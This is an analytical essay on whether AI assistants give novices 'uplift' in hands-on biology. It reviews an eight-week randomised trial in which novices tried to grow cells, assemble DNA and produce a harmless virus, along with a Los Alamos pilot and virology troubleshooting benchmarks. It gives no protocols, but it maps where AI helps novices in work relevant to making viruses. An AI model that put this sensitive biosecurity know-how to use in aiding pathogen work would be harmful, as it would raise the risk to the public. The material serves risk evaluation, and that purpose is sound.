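Noticing is probably the hardest of the three for a novice, and training does not remove the difficulty. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study of scientists who do physical work, five participants described lapses of memory or attention during hands-on tasks. Participants thought AI could help at these moments, for instance as an extra observer that would warn them about something they had missed.

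An AI that watches the work could notice what a novice misses. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called APEX, built for a cleanroom where people make tiny devices. The user wears goggles that stream video to several AI agents, which work out which step the user is on, point out errors and display the next action. In an etching task, novices with only the manual often hesitated or did steps in the wrong order, while novices with APEX were as productive as a typical experienced user. In a coating task, novices with APEX produced a film of the right thickness at the first attempt, and those with only the manual could not complete the procedure.

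These results are striking for scripted tasks. But APEX guides novices by comparing their actions with a written procedure and with recordings of experts performing the same steps. It is well suited to detecting departures from the procedure. Detecting that the procedure itself is wrong for a particular room or batch of material is a different problem, so a novice who follows every step correctly could still fail without a warning. The researchers also used APEX to develop a new fabrication procedure, which is off-script work, but they report this separately from the tests with novices. Because the comparison group had only manuals, the tests also do not show how much APEX adds to the internet or an ordinary chatbot.

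Describing a problem gets easier as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models in Hong and colleagues' trial handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A camera also helps, though less than one might expect. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, summarises an experiment in which doctors guided ambulance crews wearing smart glasses through simulated emergencies. The analysis covered fifteen teams. Teams using the glasses had fewer communication breakdowns than teams using radio, but their calls were longer than those made by phone. Shared visual attention averaged only 55.6%, and coordination was harder when the doctor missed a view. These crews were trained and had a human expert looking through their glasses, whereas a novice may not know where to point the camera.

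SecureBio's argument helps most with carrying out the fix, because this will often need only manual skill. The fix may also need a technique that the novice has never practised and would have to learn in the middle of a failing experiment. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that interactive training and automation may erode this barrier, but that a list of instructions would probably not be enough.

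Automation has already taken over some of the handwork. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. The person making the request needs much less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies, interpreted some of the results and helped with a few equipment failures, so the user relied on them as well as on the AI.

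As a rough calculation, suppose a novice meets each of the three requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others. Even with an AI that always gave the right diagnosis, the novice would resolve only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the problems. Describing a problem to the AI again raises that figure, but it doesn't help with problems the novice never noticed.

### Whether a long task can stay at the easy end

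SecureBio's first claim covers most of what a novice needs, but that may not be enough in a long task, because one failure that the novice cannot diagnose can stop the whole attempt. Such failures are a normal part of laboratory work. *LabVLA* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, lists drifting hardware, variable materials, contamination and unanticipated failures among the problems in real laboratories that benchmarks leave out.

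Suppose that a task produces eight problems, that one problem in ten is new, and that the novice can fix the documented problems but not the new ones. The novice then succeeds only if none of the eight is new, which has a chance of $0.9^8$, or about 43%. More than half of all attempts therefore include at least one problem the novice can't fix. If the AI's judgement resolves half of the new problems, as in the calculation above, the success rate rises to $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

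In this example, people with only the internet succeed 43% of the time and people with AI 66%, and the whole difference comes from new failures. On a purely scripted version of the task, both groups would do equally well and a trial would find no uplift, so the uplift appears when the task leaves the script instead of collapsing. The example is extreme, since AI can presumably also help people learn the easy skills faster. But if SecureBio is right about those skills and AI can supply the missing judgement, a trial that keeps to the script could miss most of the uplift.

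## The view that average novice results are the wrong measure

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with and without AI. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people thought this confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak to help. A third group thinks data like these can't settle the dispute. Some of them would study people with more training, some would look for rare successes instead of average results, and some would stop using significance tests.

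### People with some training

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks AI helps people with intermediate skills most. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the most capable groups can already do terrible things without AI, and he was sceptical that novices could do much even with it. He suspects that companies built their safety thresholds around novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful, and so easier to study than postdocs and professors.

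He says the companies reasoned that novices would benefit first because they have the furthest to go. His counterexample is programming, where Anthropic's assistant Claude Code helps software engineers far more than people who have never written code. He thinks PhD students may already be getting a lot of help with biology while novices get only a little.

This is probably because training helps people use the advice. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They expect specialists to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Someone who has grown cells before knows roughly what healthy ones look like, so they notice trouble sooner and are more likely to reject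 an instruction that makes no sense.

If this view is right, novice uplift is a late warning sign. A developer that waited for novices to succeed before tightening its safeguards might find that more experienced people had already been getting dangerous help for several generations of models.

Moulange's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. Advice makes the most difference in the middle, because people at the bottom fail even with help and people at the top succeed without it. Moulange agreed, and the two noted that the curve shifts with the difficulty of the task. Some invented numbers show why this matters for collapse. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by four, and leaving the written procedure divides them by 20.

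| | Scripted, without AI | Scripted, with AI | Gain | Off script, without AI | Off script, with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.15 points |
| Some training | 40% | 73% | 33 points | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| Expert | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 49% | 79% | 30 points |

The beginner's gain almost vanishes when the task departs from the written procedure, and a trial of novices would probably report a sharp drop in benefit. But the AI is exactly as helpful as before, and the expert's gain has grown from 4 points to 30. The drop among novices may therefore mean only that the task has become too hard for them, and it does not show that AI has become useless to everyone.

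The table also shows that whether "the middle gains most" depends on how gains are measured. AI roughly quadruples the beginner's success rate in both conditions, a larger multiple than anyone else gets. Moulange's claim is about extra successes per person, not ratios.

There is little direct evidence for Moulange's view. As of mid-2026, there seemed to be no published wet-lab trial comparing trained people with and without AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported an early written test in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students were randomised, as separate groups, to work with or without GPT-4. With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Moulange relies more on Anthropic's later tests with PhD-level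 participants, in which newer models helped more, though he admits the samples were small.

Other results fit his view less well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-only tasks from about 5% to over 17%, so a model can help untrained people considerably when no hands-on work is involved. Hong and colleagues found that prior experience of biology made no significant difference to the effect of AI in their laboratory trial, and the estimated benefit was smaller for people with more experience. That is weak evidence against Moulange, because everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

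### The case for studying novices anyway

One reply to the critics is that official thresholds are about people with little training, so evaluators need evidence about those people. This is only a partial answer, because Anthropic's threshold also covers people with a science degree. A science graduate may be closer to the people Chan and colleagues have in mind than to someone with almost no laboratory experience, so a trial with biology graduates might fit Anthropic's threshold better than the novice trials do. Moulange objects to the thresholds themselves, so their wording can't show whether he is right.

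A better reply is that novices are by far the largest group. Probably a few million Americans hold a biology degree, judging by the number awarded each year, and adults without one outnumber them by very roughly a hundred to one. If both groups are equally likely to try, then for every trained person who attempts the scripted task with AI, there are 100 beginners, and the rates in the table imply about 3.9 successes among the beginners and 0.73 for the trained person. Off the script, the figures are 0.2 and 0.12, so beginners would still account for most of the successes even where AI adds almost nothing to their chances.

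But novices' lead when the task departs from the written procedure is small, and it would disappear if trained people were twice as likely as novices to try. Nobody knows how training relates to the inclination to do harm. Moulange's example of a highly capable individual is a leading American anthrax specialist who was allegedly behind the 2001 letter attacks. One case cannot show how often trained people try to do harm, but it is a reason not to assume that the danger comes from novices just because there are more of them.

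The people who run novice trials mostly accept that other groups need study too. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published a post by a researcher who helped run Hong and colleagues' trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher says that it directly addressed only one threat, and that trials with experts will be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. The researcher wants pilots of expert trials to start now.

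Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, which makes two groups of them hard to match. Some critics of the novice trials therefore suggest comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half would start with AI and half without. This would account for most of the variation between people, but experts who started with AI could apply what they learned from it to the second task.

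Forecasters seem to find novice results only somewhat informative. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a strong forecasting record. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results of the novice trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

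The researchers also asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median risk estimate then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift among novices only about doubled it. These estimates are opinions, and some of the risk comes from laboratory accidents unrelated to novices. Still, the forecasters evidently thought the trial measured something that matters, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is simply the wrong measure.

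### What an average can hide

Another objection is that the most capable few may matter more than the average participant, because a single success could be a catastrophe. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects. Researchers can't recruit actual attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

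Suppose that 2% of people are very good at getting help from AI, and that using it raises their chance of success from 10% to 60%. Everyone else succeeds 5% of the time with or without it. The overall success rate is then 5.1% without AI and 6.1% with it, and a trial would need about 8,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A group of 77, like the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial, would have a 21% chance of including none of the people AI helps. A trial of that size would almost certainly show no significant uplift, even though AI makes 2% of people six times as likely to succeed.

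The group without AI also includes talented people. If the talented 2% in the example succeed 60% of the time with or without AI, the AI group's success rate is still 6.1% and its successes look just as impressive, but the uplift is zero. Finding a few capable people in the AI group therefore does not show that AI helped unless capable people in the other group are counted too. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about as many people finished the core workflow without AI as with it.

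When a trial records only success or failure, the average is the success rate, so it includes rare successes. Multiplying that rate by the number of people who try gives the expected number of successes. But trials are too small to measure low rates precisely, and their participants may not resemble the people who would try. When a trial records scores instead, the average is more misleading, because a few people could go from poor to excellent while the mean barely moved.

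A capable minority is also not always more worrying than the same average success rate spread evenly. If everyone has a 5% chance at each attempt, about 40% of people will succeed at least once in ten attempts, whereas if one person in twenty always succeeds and the rest never can, only 5% will.

The minority may grow as people get used to AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used a chatbot would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use one. Hong and colleagues found no significant extra benefit for people who reported more experience with chatbots, though self-reported experience may be a poor guide to skill.

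Novices succeed even less often when a task departs from the written procedure, so an average is even more likely to miss a minority who can cope. Everyone in the trial has to attempt this off-script task, including those who failed the scripted one. Testing only those who finished the scripted task, because they seem the most dangerous, would bias the comparison. If AI helps weaker people finish, those who finish with AI will be less able on average than those who finish without it. They could then do worse on the off-script task even though AI was helping every one of them, and the trial would wrongly suggest that AI had stopped helping.

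### Describing or testing

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory go further and reject significance tests for uplift studies. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they argue that participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the AI, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and split the task into independent segments so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

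Their own pilot shows why this appeals to them. It had five people in each group, too few for a meaningful significance test, but watching the participants showed what went wrong. An early version used a model that could see and talk, and the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A count of successes would not have shown what had confused the participants.

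Variation between people is a poor reason to give up on testing, though, because random assignment is designed to deal with it. Variation makes the estimate of uplift less precise, and the usual remedy is to recruit more people. The researchers' better argument is that models change faster than anyone can run large trials. They suggest running one or a few large studies to find the points in a task where AI helps, then turning those points into tests that developers can repeat on each new model.

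They also say that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That is doubtful, because OpenAI's framework requires someone to decide whether a model counts as High.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues the opposite. It asks researchers to register their outcomes, subgroups and analysis before collecting data, and to treat a new claim about the effects of AI as well supported only if the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. Registration matters most for rich datasets like the one the Los Alamos researchers want. If a study has 20 independent measures and there is no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fall below 0.05 by luck. A researcher who had not named the main outcome in advance could then report that one.

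The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect came about. Nobody has yet shown that following all 33 guidelines improves research, and small teams may not be able to do so. Even a ten-person pilot can meet the more modest request in *STREAM (ChemBio)* to state clearly what the study was and was not large enough to show.

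Describing what participants did can also correct the statistics. In the records of Hong and colleagues' trial, 56 people with AI chose the right materials for one task. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a combination and method in their final attempt that could have worked. Many failures that looked like poor handwork were therefore failures of planning, and some came from wrong advice. But a recount like this doesn't measure uplift until someone does the same for the group without AI.

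Collapse is especially hard to test because it is a difference between two uplifts. According to the guidelines, such a comparison needs about four times as many people as a simple effect, and the stricter p-value adds roughly another 70%. If 100 people are enough to test a simple effect by ordinary standards, a test of collapse would need nearly 700. Few laboratory trials will reach that size, so much of the evidence about work that departs from the written procedure will probably come from watching people. An observer can record separately whether a novice noticed the problem, asked about it and received a correct answer, while a success rate combines these steps. The observer also has to watch people without AI to find out whether AI made recovery more likely.

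## Laboratory trials with novices

Researchers have seldom observed untrained people doing hands-on laboratory work with an AI assistant. Hong and colleagues describe earlier attempts as very small, short or both. Their own trial is by far the largest. What it shows about tacit knowledge depends on what participants had to work out for themselves and where they went wrong.

### A goal and an inventory

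Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from a biological science. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The novices had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus were the core of the trial, because anyone making a virus from scratch has to do all three.

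The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before they knew which group they would join. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

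The internet group had no AI, not even the summaries that search engines now show. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not email or message anyone. The AI group could not ask other people for help either. Outside a trial, a novice without AI could ask on a forum, so the trial may make AI look slightly more useful than it would be in practice.

Participants received a goal and a pass mark for each task, but no method and no training on the equipment. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Published methods exist for this kind of work, but they don't cover which items to choose from this inventory or how to operate the machines in this lab. Participants therefore had to adapt to local conditions from the first day.

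The researchers supplied only small quantities of material for the trial, which limited how much virus anyone could produce, including their own staff. After the trial, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, they cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level to match what their staff had achieved.

The trial was unscripted and measured uplift for one mixture of documented and undocumented difficulties. It did not measure the effect of leaving the script, because the researchers ran no second version of the tasks with full instructions and matching materials for comparison. They also did not plant any failures. A low figure could mean that AI helped with the documented difficulties but not the undocumented ones, or that it helped little with either.

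### Four successes against five

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal.

The researchers planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, based on pilot simulations. The actual rates were far lower, which left the trial too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI tripled the odds, the chance was still only 73%.

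Outsiders were too optimistic as well. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, whose median prediction was that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The 17 virologists in the survey, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most, with median predictions of 40% and 30%. With so few virologists this may be chance, but it resembles the overconfidence that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley encountered among former weapons scientists.

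The low success rates give some support to sceptics who doubt that novices can do this work. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials, unlimited attempts and no need for secrecy, yet 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks. This shows how hard the work is for a beginner in eight weeks, but success could be this rare even if AI doubled everyone's chances, an effect the trial could easily have missed.

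The nine people who completed both tasks were probably not just lucky. Across both groups, 23 people produced the virus and 26 assembled the DNA. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, about four people would have completed both. Some participants were evidently more capable or persistent than the rest, as critics of average results suspect. But five of the nine had no AI, so there is no sign that AI created this capable minority.

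Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test suggest the same thing. Participants who scored higher were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and this relationship was about equally strong in the groups with and without AI. AI does not seem to have made up for lower general ability or given the most able participants an extra advantage. However, only 127 participants took the test, and they took it at the end of the trial, so a moderate difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed.

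### Where AI seemed to help

The individual tasks give a more favourable picture of AI, because more people completed them.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 14 points | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −3 points | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 6 points | 1.54 |
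| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 4 points | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1 point | 0.79 |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells was the closest to significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues separately analysed the 128 people who followed the trial through, nearly all of whom qualified by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that analysis, 51 of 64 people with AI (79.7%) and 40 of 64 without it (62.5%) succeeded at growing cells (p = 0.025).

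This second result adds less to the first than it seems to. Among all participants, 53 people with AI and 42 without it succeeded, a lead of 11. The lead was also 11 among those who followed the trial through. The gap in percentages widened because the researchers excluded 25 people, nearly all of whom had failed. Excluding people based on what they did after random assignment also makes the groups less comparable, though equal numbers remained in each. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from AI, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. AI most likely did help people grow cells, but the evidence falls well short of the 0.005 threshold that some trial specialists want for new claims about AI.

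The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. This task depends on tacit skills that trainees usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or AI, which left AI less room to help. Their success is good evidence for what Jia and colleagues say about basic skills, and it counts against the view that such skills pass only from person to person.

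Because the numbers were small, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. The model gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This implies about an 86% chance that AI helps at all, and it probably does not multiply the success rate on a single task by more than 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

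The model's estimate of AI's effect on the three core tasks together was a factor of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the gains would compound and nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But these tasks were not independent, and AI brought no visible benefit in assembling DNA.

The researchers also split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with AI ahead at 16.) The steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because a person who never starts a task also counts as missing from every later step. More people in the AI group started, so that group would tend to stay ahead at later steps. For each task as a whole, the researchers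 put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

Helping novices get started may be useful, but this mostly means helping them find and understand a method, as one would expect from an assistant that is good with documents. It does not show that the assistant can help them fix an experiment that has gone wrong.

### Photographs and videos

Novices who rely on an AI's judgement have to tell it or show it what is happening at the bench. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of participants apparently never sent the AI a photograph. The true share may be smaller, because the researchers could count only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models, and some participants may have sent theirs to Anthropic's. Even so, many participants probably tried to describe things they could have shown.

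The researcher who wrote about the trial for METR thinks this is one reason the trial might underestimate AI, since images could help with troubleshooting and people may be slow to learn how to use a model well. The data neither confirm nor refute this. Participants who sent more images, or exchanged more text with the models, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But people in trouble have more reason to ask for help, so if the weakest participants asked most often and the AI helped them, heavy and light users could have similar success rates.

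In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group could use models from three companies and may have split its votes among them, so AI as a whole could still have received more votes than YouTube. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration conveys manual technique better than reading about it, which fits the sceptics' claim that some skills cannot be taught in words. But anyone can watch a video without an apprenticeship, so if videos teach much of the manual technique, novices can learn it without AI.

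Between the second week and the eighth, people who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while people who did not have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work itself was probably not why the AI users' opinions fell. They had apparently noticed that some of the help was poor. It is harder to know which answers to reject, however, and the records of the DNA task suggest that many participants could not tell.

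### Planning mistakes that looked like clumsy hands

To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set the researchers had prepared, and then a method for joining them. They could do all of this at a computer before handling any materials. A chatbot ought to be most useful at this stage, and tacit knowledge least important.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the choice of materials did not at first seem to be where people failed.

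Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. A request that included the right pieces didn't show that the person knew which ones were right, so the team checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| People in the AI group | First count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
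| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed. On the first count, 44 failed after making the right choice, so poor handwork seemed to be the cause. On the recount, 31 of the 48 had followed a plan that could not have worked however well they carried it out, and the other 17 had a workable one. The recount therefore lowers the share of failures that could be due to handwork from 92% to 35%.

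The notebooks show that the plans were wrong but not where the mistakes came from, so the team read the conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but did not request the correct ones any sooner.

Among those with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded. On the first count, it would have been 12 of 56 (21%). The team presents 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the hands-on stage, because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. They may well have done worse, since a person careful enough to get the plan right is probably also more careful at the bench.

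Counting only the last attempt could also push the figure up. A participant might start with the right pieces, spoil the first attempt through poor technique, ask the AI what went wrong, and switch to the wrong pieces on its advice. The recount would class that person as having failed at planning and drop them from the calculation, although the trouble began with poor technique. Successful participants would stay in, since success shows that their plan was workable. There is no count of how many people followed such a path, but it is the sort of thing that happens when a novice with an unreliable adviser departs from the written procedure.

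If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan at the start and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is an upper limit, and the real gain would probably be smaller, but better advice could have turned the one task where AI seemed not to help into one of those where it helped most.

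The recount weakens the usual sceptical reading of the trial, because most of these failures came from a lack of explicit information that a better model could supply, not from a lack of knowledge that nobody can put into words. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 ones made. However, they compared the models' answers, which does not show how much better novices would do with the newer models.

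But the recount strengthens another of the sceptics' claims, that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. Participants had eight weeks, and they could send finished samples for analysis and get the results within a day. Yet in their final attempts, more than half of the people who requested materials were using a plan that could not succeed. An unworkable plan may often have produced nothing worth sending, in which case participants would have known that something was wrong but not what.

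### Ten people at Los Alamos

The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* is far smaller, but somebody watched every participant. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten of its employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. They were given a common laboratory task that took three days, and they had to complete each day's work before starting the next. A technician had already checked that the task could be done with the supplied materials.

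On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. This difference is consistent with either a large benefit from AI or none. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Participants had most of their trouble on the second day.

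People who failed could try again. Four of the five people with AI finished within two attempts, as did probably three of the five in the internet group. The paper's text gives that total of three but includes only one new success on the second try, which would make two, while its results table lists two new successes. If three is right, the AI group's lead shrank from two people to one. That would fit with AI mainly helping beginners avoid early mistakes that a second attempt would correct anyway, but with groups of five the change could easily be due to chance.

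A laboratory test found the intended product in samples from three of the four people who finished with AI, and from two of the three who finished without it. The remaining person in each group had completed all three days, apparently without trouble, but had not made the product and would not have known without the test. These are only two people, but they illustrate how a novice can have a problem without having any reason to ask for help.

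The pilot provides little evidence about how people recover from trouble, because experts helped participants who got stuck. When participants said they were stuck, an expert offered assistance, such as help wording another prompt, and when they reached a complete impasse, an expert gave them brief guidance before they tried again. The researchers wanted each person to get through as much of the task as possible, which is sensible in a pilot. But a test of off-script performance begins when someone gets stuck, and an expert who steps in then supplies the judgement that was supposed to come from the novice and the AI. The paper does not report how often this happened in each group, so even the comparison between the groups could be misleading.

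The paper's most useful observation is that the talking version of the AI, which the researchers tried first, described a red button that did not exist. Volunteers generally found the spoken and visual help distracting and went back to the text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to prefer it. Switching to o1, which worked through text, seemed to stop the AI from inventing buttons, but participants complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

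Novices can spot some kinds of wrong advice more easily than others. When the AI invented a red button, the volunteers were confused, but they could see that the machine didn't have one and knew that the instruction did not fit. A novice who cannot read a DNA sequence has no way to see that a piece of DNA is the wrong one. Novices may therefore cope well with an AI's mistakes about visible things but badly with its mistakes about invisible things, and a single rate of "wrong advice" would hide the difference.

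### Whether the help faded off the script

Neither study compared work that followed a written procedure with work that departed from it, but the tasks in the larger trial differed in how closely they followed standard guidance. Growing cells is much the same in any laboratory, and Hong and colleagues found that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for it from the AI. To assemble the DNA, participants had to analyze a set of pieces that the researchers had prepared for the trial. Participants with AI led by 14 points on growing cells but trailed by 3 points on assembling DNA, so AI's advantage appears to have collapsed.

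The comparison is too weak to settle the question. The 95% interval runs from −2 to 28 points for growing cells and from −15 to 9 for assembling DNA, so the true effects could be the same. The tasks also opened at different times and differed in difficulty. Producing the virus was another demanding task in which participants had to choose from the inventory, and the AI group did better at it. AI helped most with growing cells when the effect is measured in percentage points, but the risk ratios were higher for producing the virus and measuring RNA, at which few people succeeded.

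Another way to check whether AI's help fades is to compare the AI group's lead at an intermediate mark, which the researchers set fairly late in each task, with its lead at the finish. If AI helped with the early, well-documented part and then became useless as problems piled up, the lead should shrink between the two points. These are the numbers of people who reached each point.

| Task | Intermediate mark: AI | Intermediate mark: internet | Finish: AI | Finish: internet |
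|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

(More people with AI produced enough virus than reached its intermediate mark, because the mark measured something else and the researchers had lowered the final pass mark.)

From the intermediate marks to the finish, the AI group's lead shrank for measuring RNA and became a deficit for assembling DNA, but it grew for the other two tasks. Across all four tasks, the lead totaled 20 people at the intermediate marks and 17 at the finish. This check is rough because the numbers are small and the late part of a task is not always the part that departs from the written procedure. Still, if the AI's help had generally failed late in the tasks, the lead should have shrunk more consistently. The results fit better with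 an assistant that helped a little throughout and gave bad advice on one task.

How newer models would do is still unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find more uplift because the advice has improved. The forecasters were much more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before the recount appeared, and they may have overcorrected because their first predictions were far too high.

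Better planning advice would mainly help people like the 31 whose plans could not have worked. It would not help the 17 who had a workable plan and failed anyway, because they needed to find out what had gone wrong at the bench.

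## Can AI diagnose unexpected failures, and can novices use the diagnosis?

An AI could have helped those 17 people only if it could work out what had gone wrong and they could get that answer from it. Researchers have tested the first condition much more often, because doing so requires no participants or laboratory. They write questions about failed experiments, give them to a model and mark the answers. On several of these tests, the best models now outscore nearly all the experts. Novices with access to the same models often do worse than the models alone, even when an expert has written the question for them.

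### Trouble that a web search does not explain

SecureBio built the best-known of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes a laboratory problem, and the person or model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search.

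In the version that most evaluators use, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and no help from AI or colleagues. They may still have judged most statements correctly, since someone who is right about each statement 78% of the time would get a six-statement question entirely right only $0.78^6$, or about 22%, of the time.

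OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, which on the same assumption means judging about 91% of statements correctly. OpenAI's o3, the leading model of early 2025, scored 43.8%. Progress on this test has slowed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the changes in the November model as mixed, with no clear jump in biology.

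Models decline some questions about dangerous work, which makes these figures harder to interpret. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct, which is 63.1% for Astra on the virology test. This adjustment made a much larger difference on 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, raising Astra's score from 63% to 90%. Without safeguards, the same model would presumably score between the unadjusted figure and the upper bound.

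A few virologists agreed on the correct answer to each virology question. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed scattered remarks from papers, forums and patents, and so can reproduce what experts believe collectively, while any one expert knows only part of it. If so, models should be best at diagnosing problems that many laboratories have had, even if nobody has written them up properly, and should have less to draw on when the cause is specific to one laboratory. The test can't include failures that no expert can explain, because there would be no answer to mark against. It therefore covers failures that are already known in the field, though they are new to a novice with a search engine.

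### Published and unpublished methods

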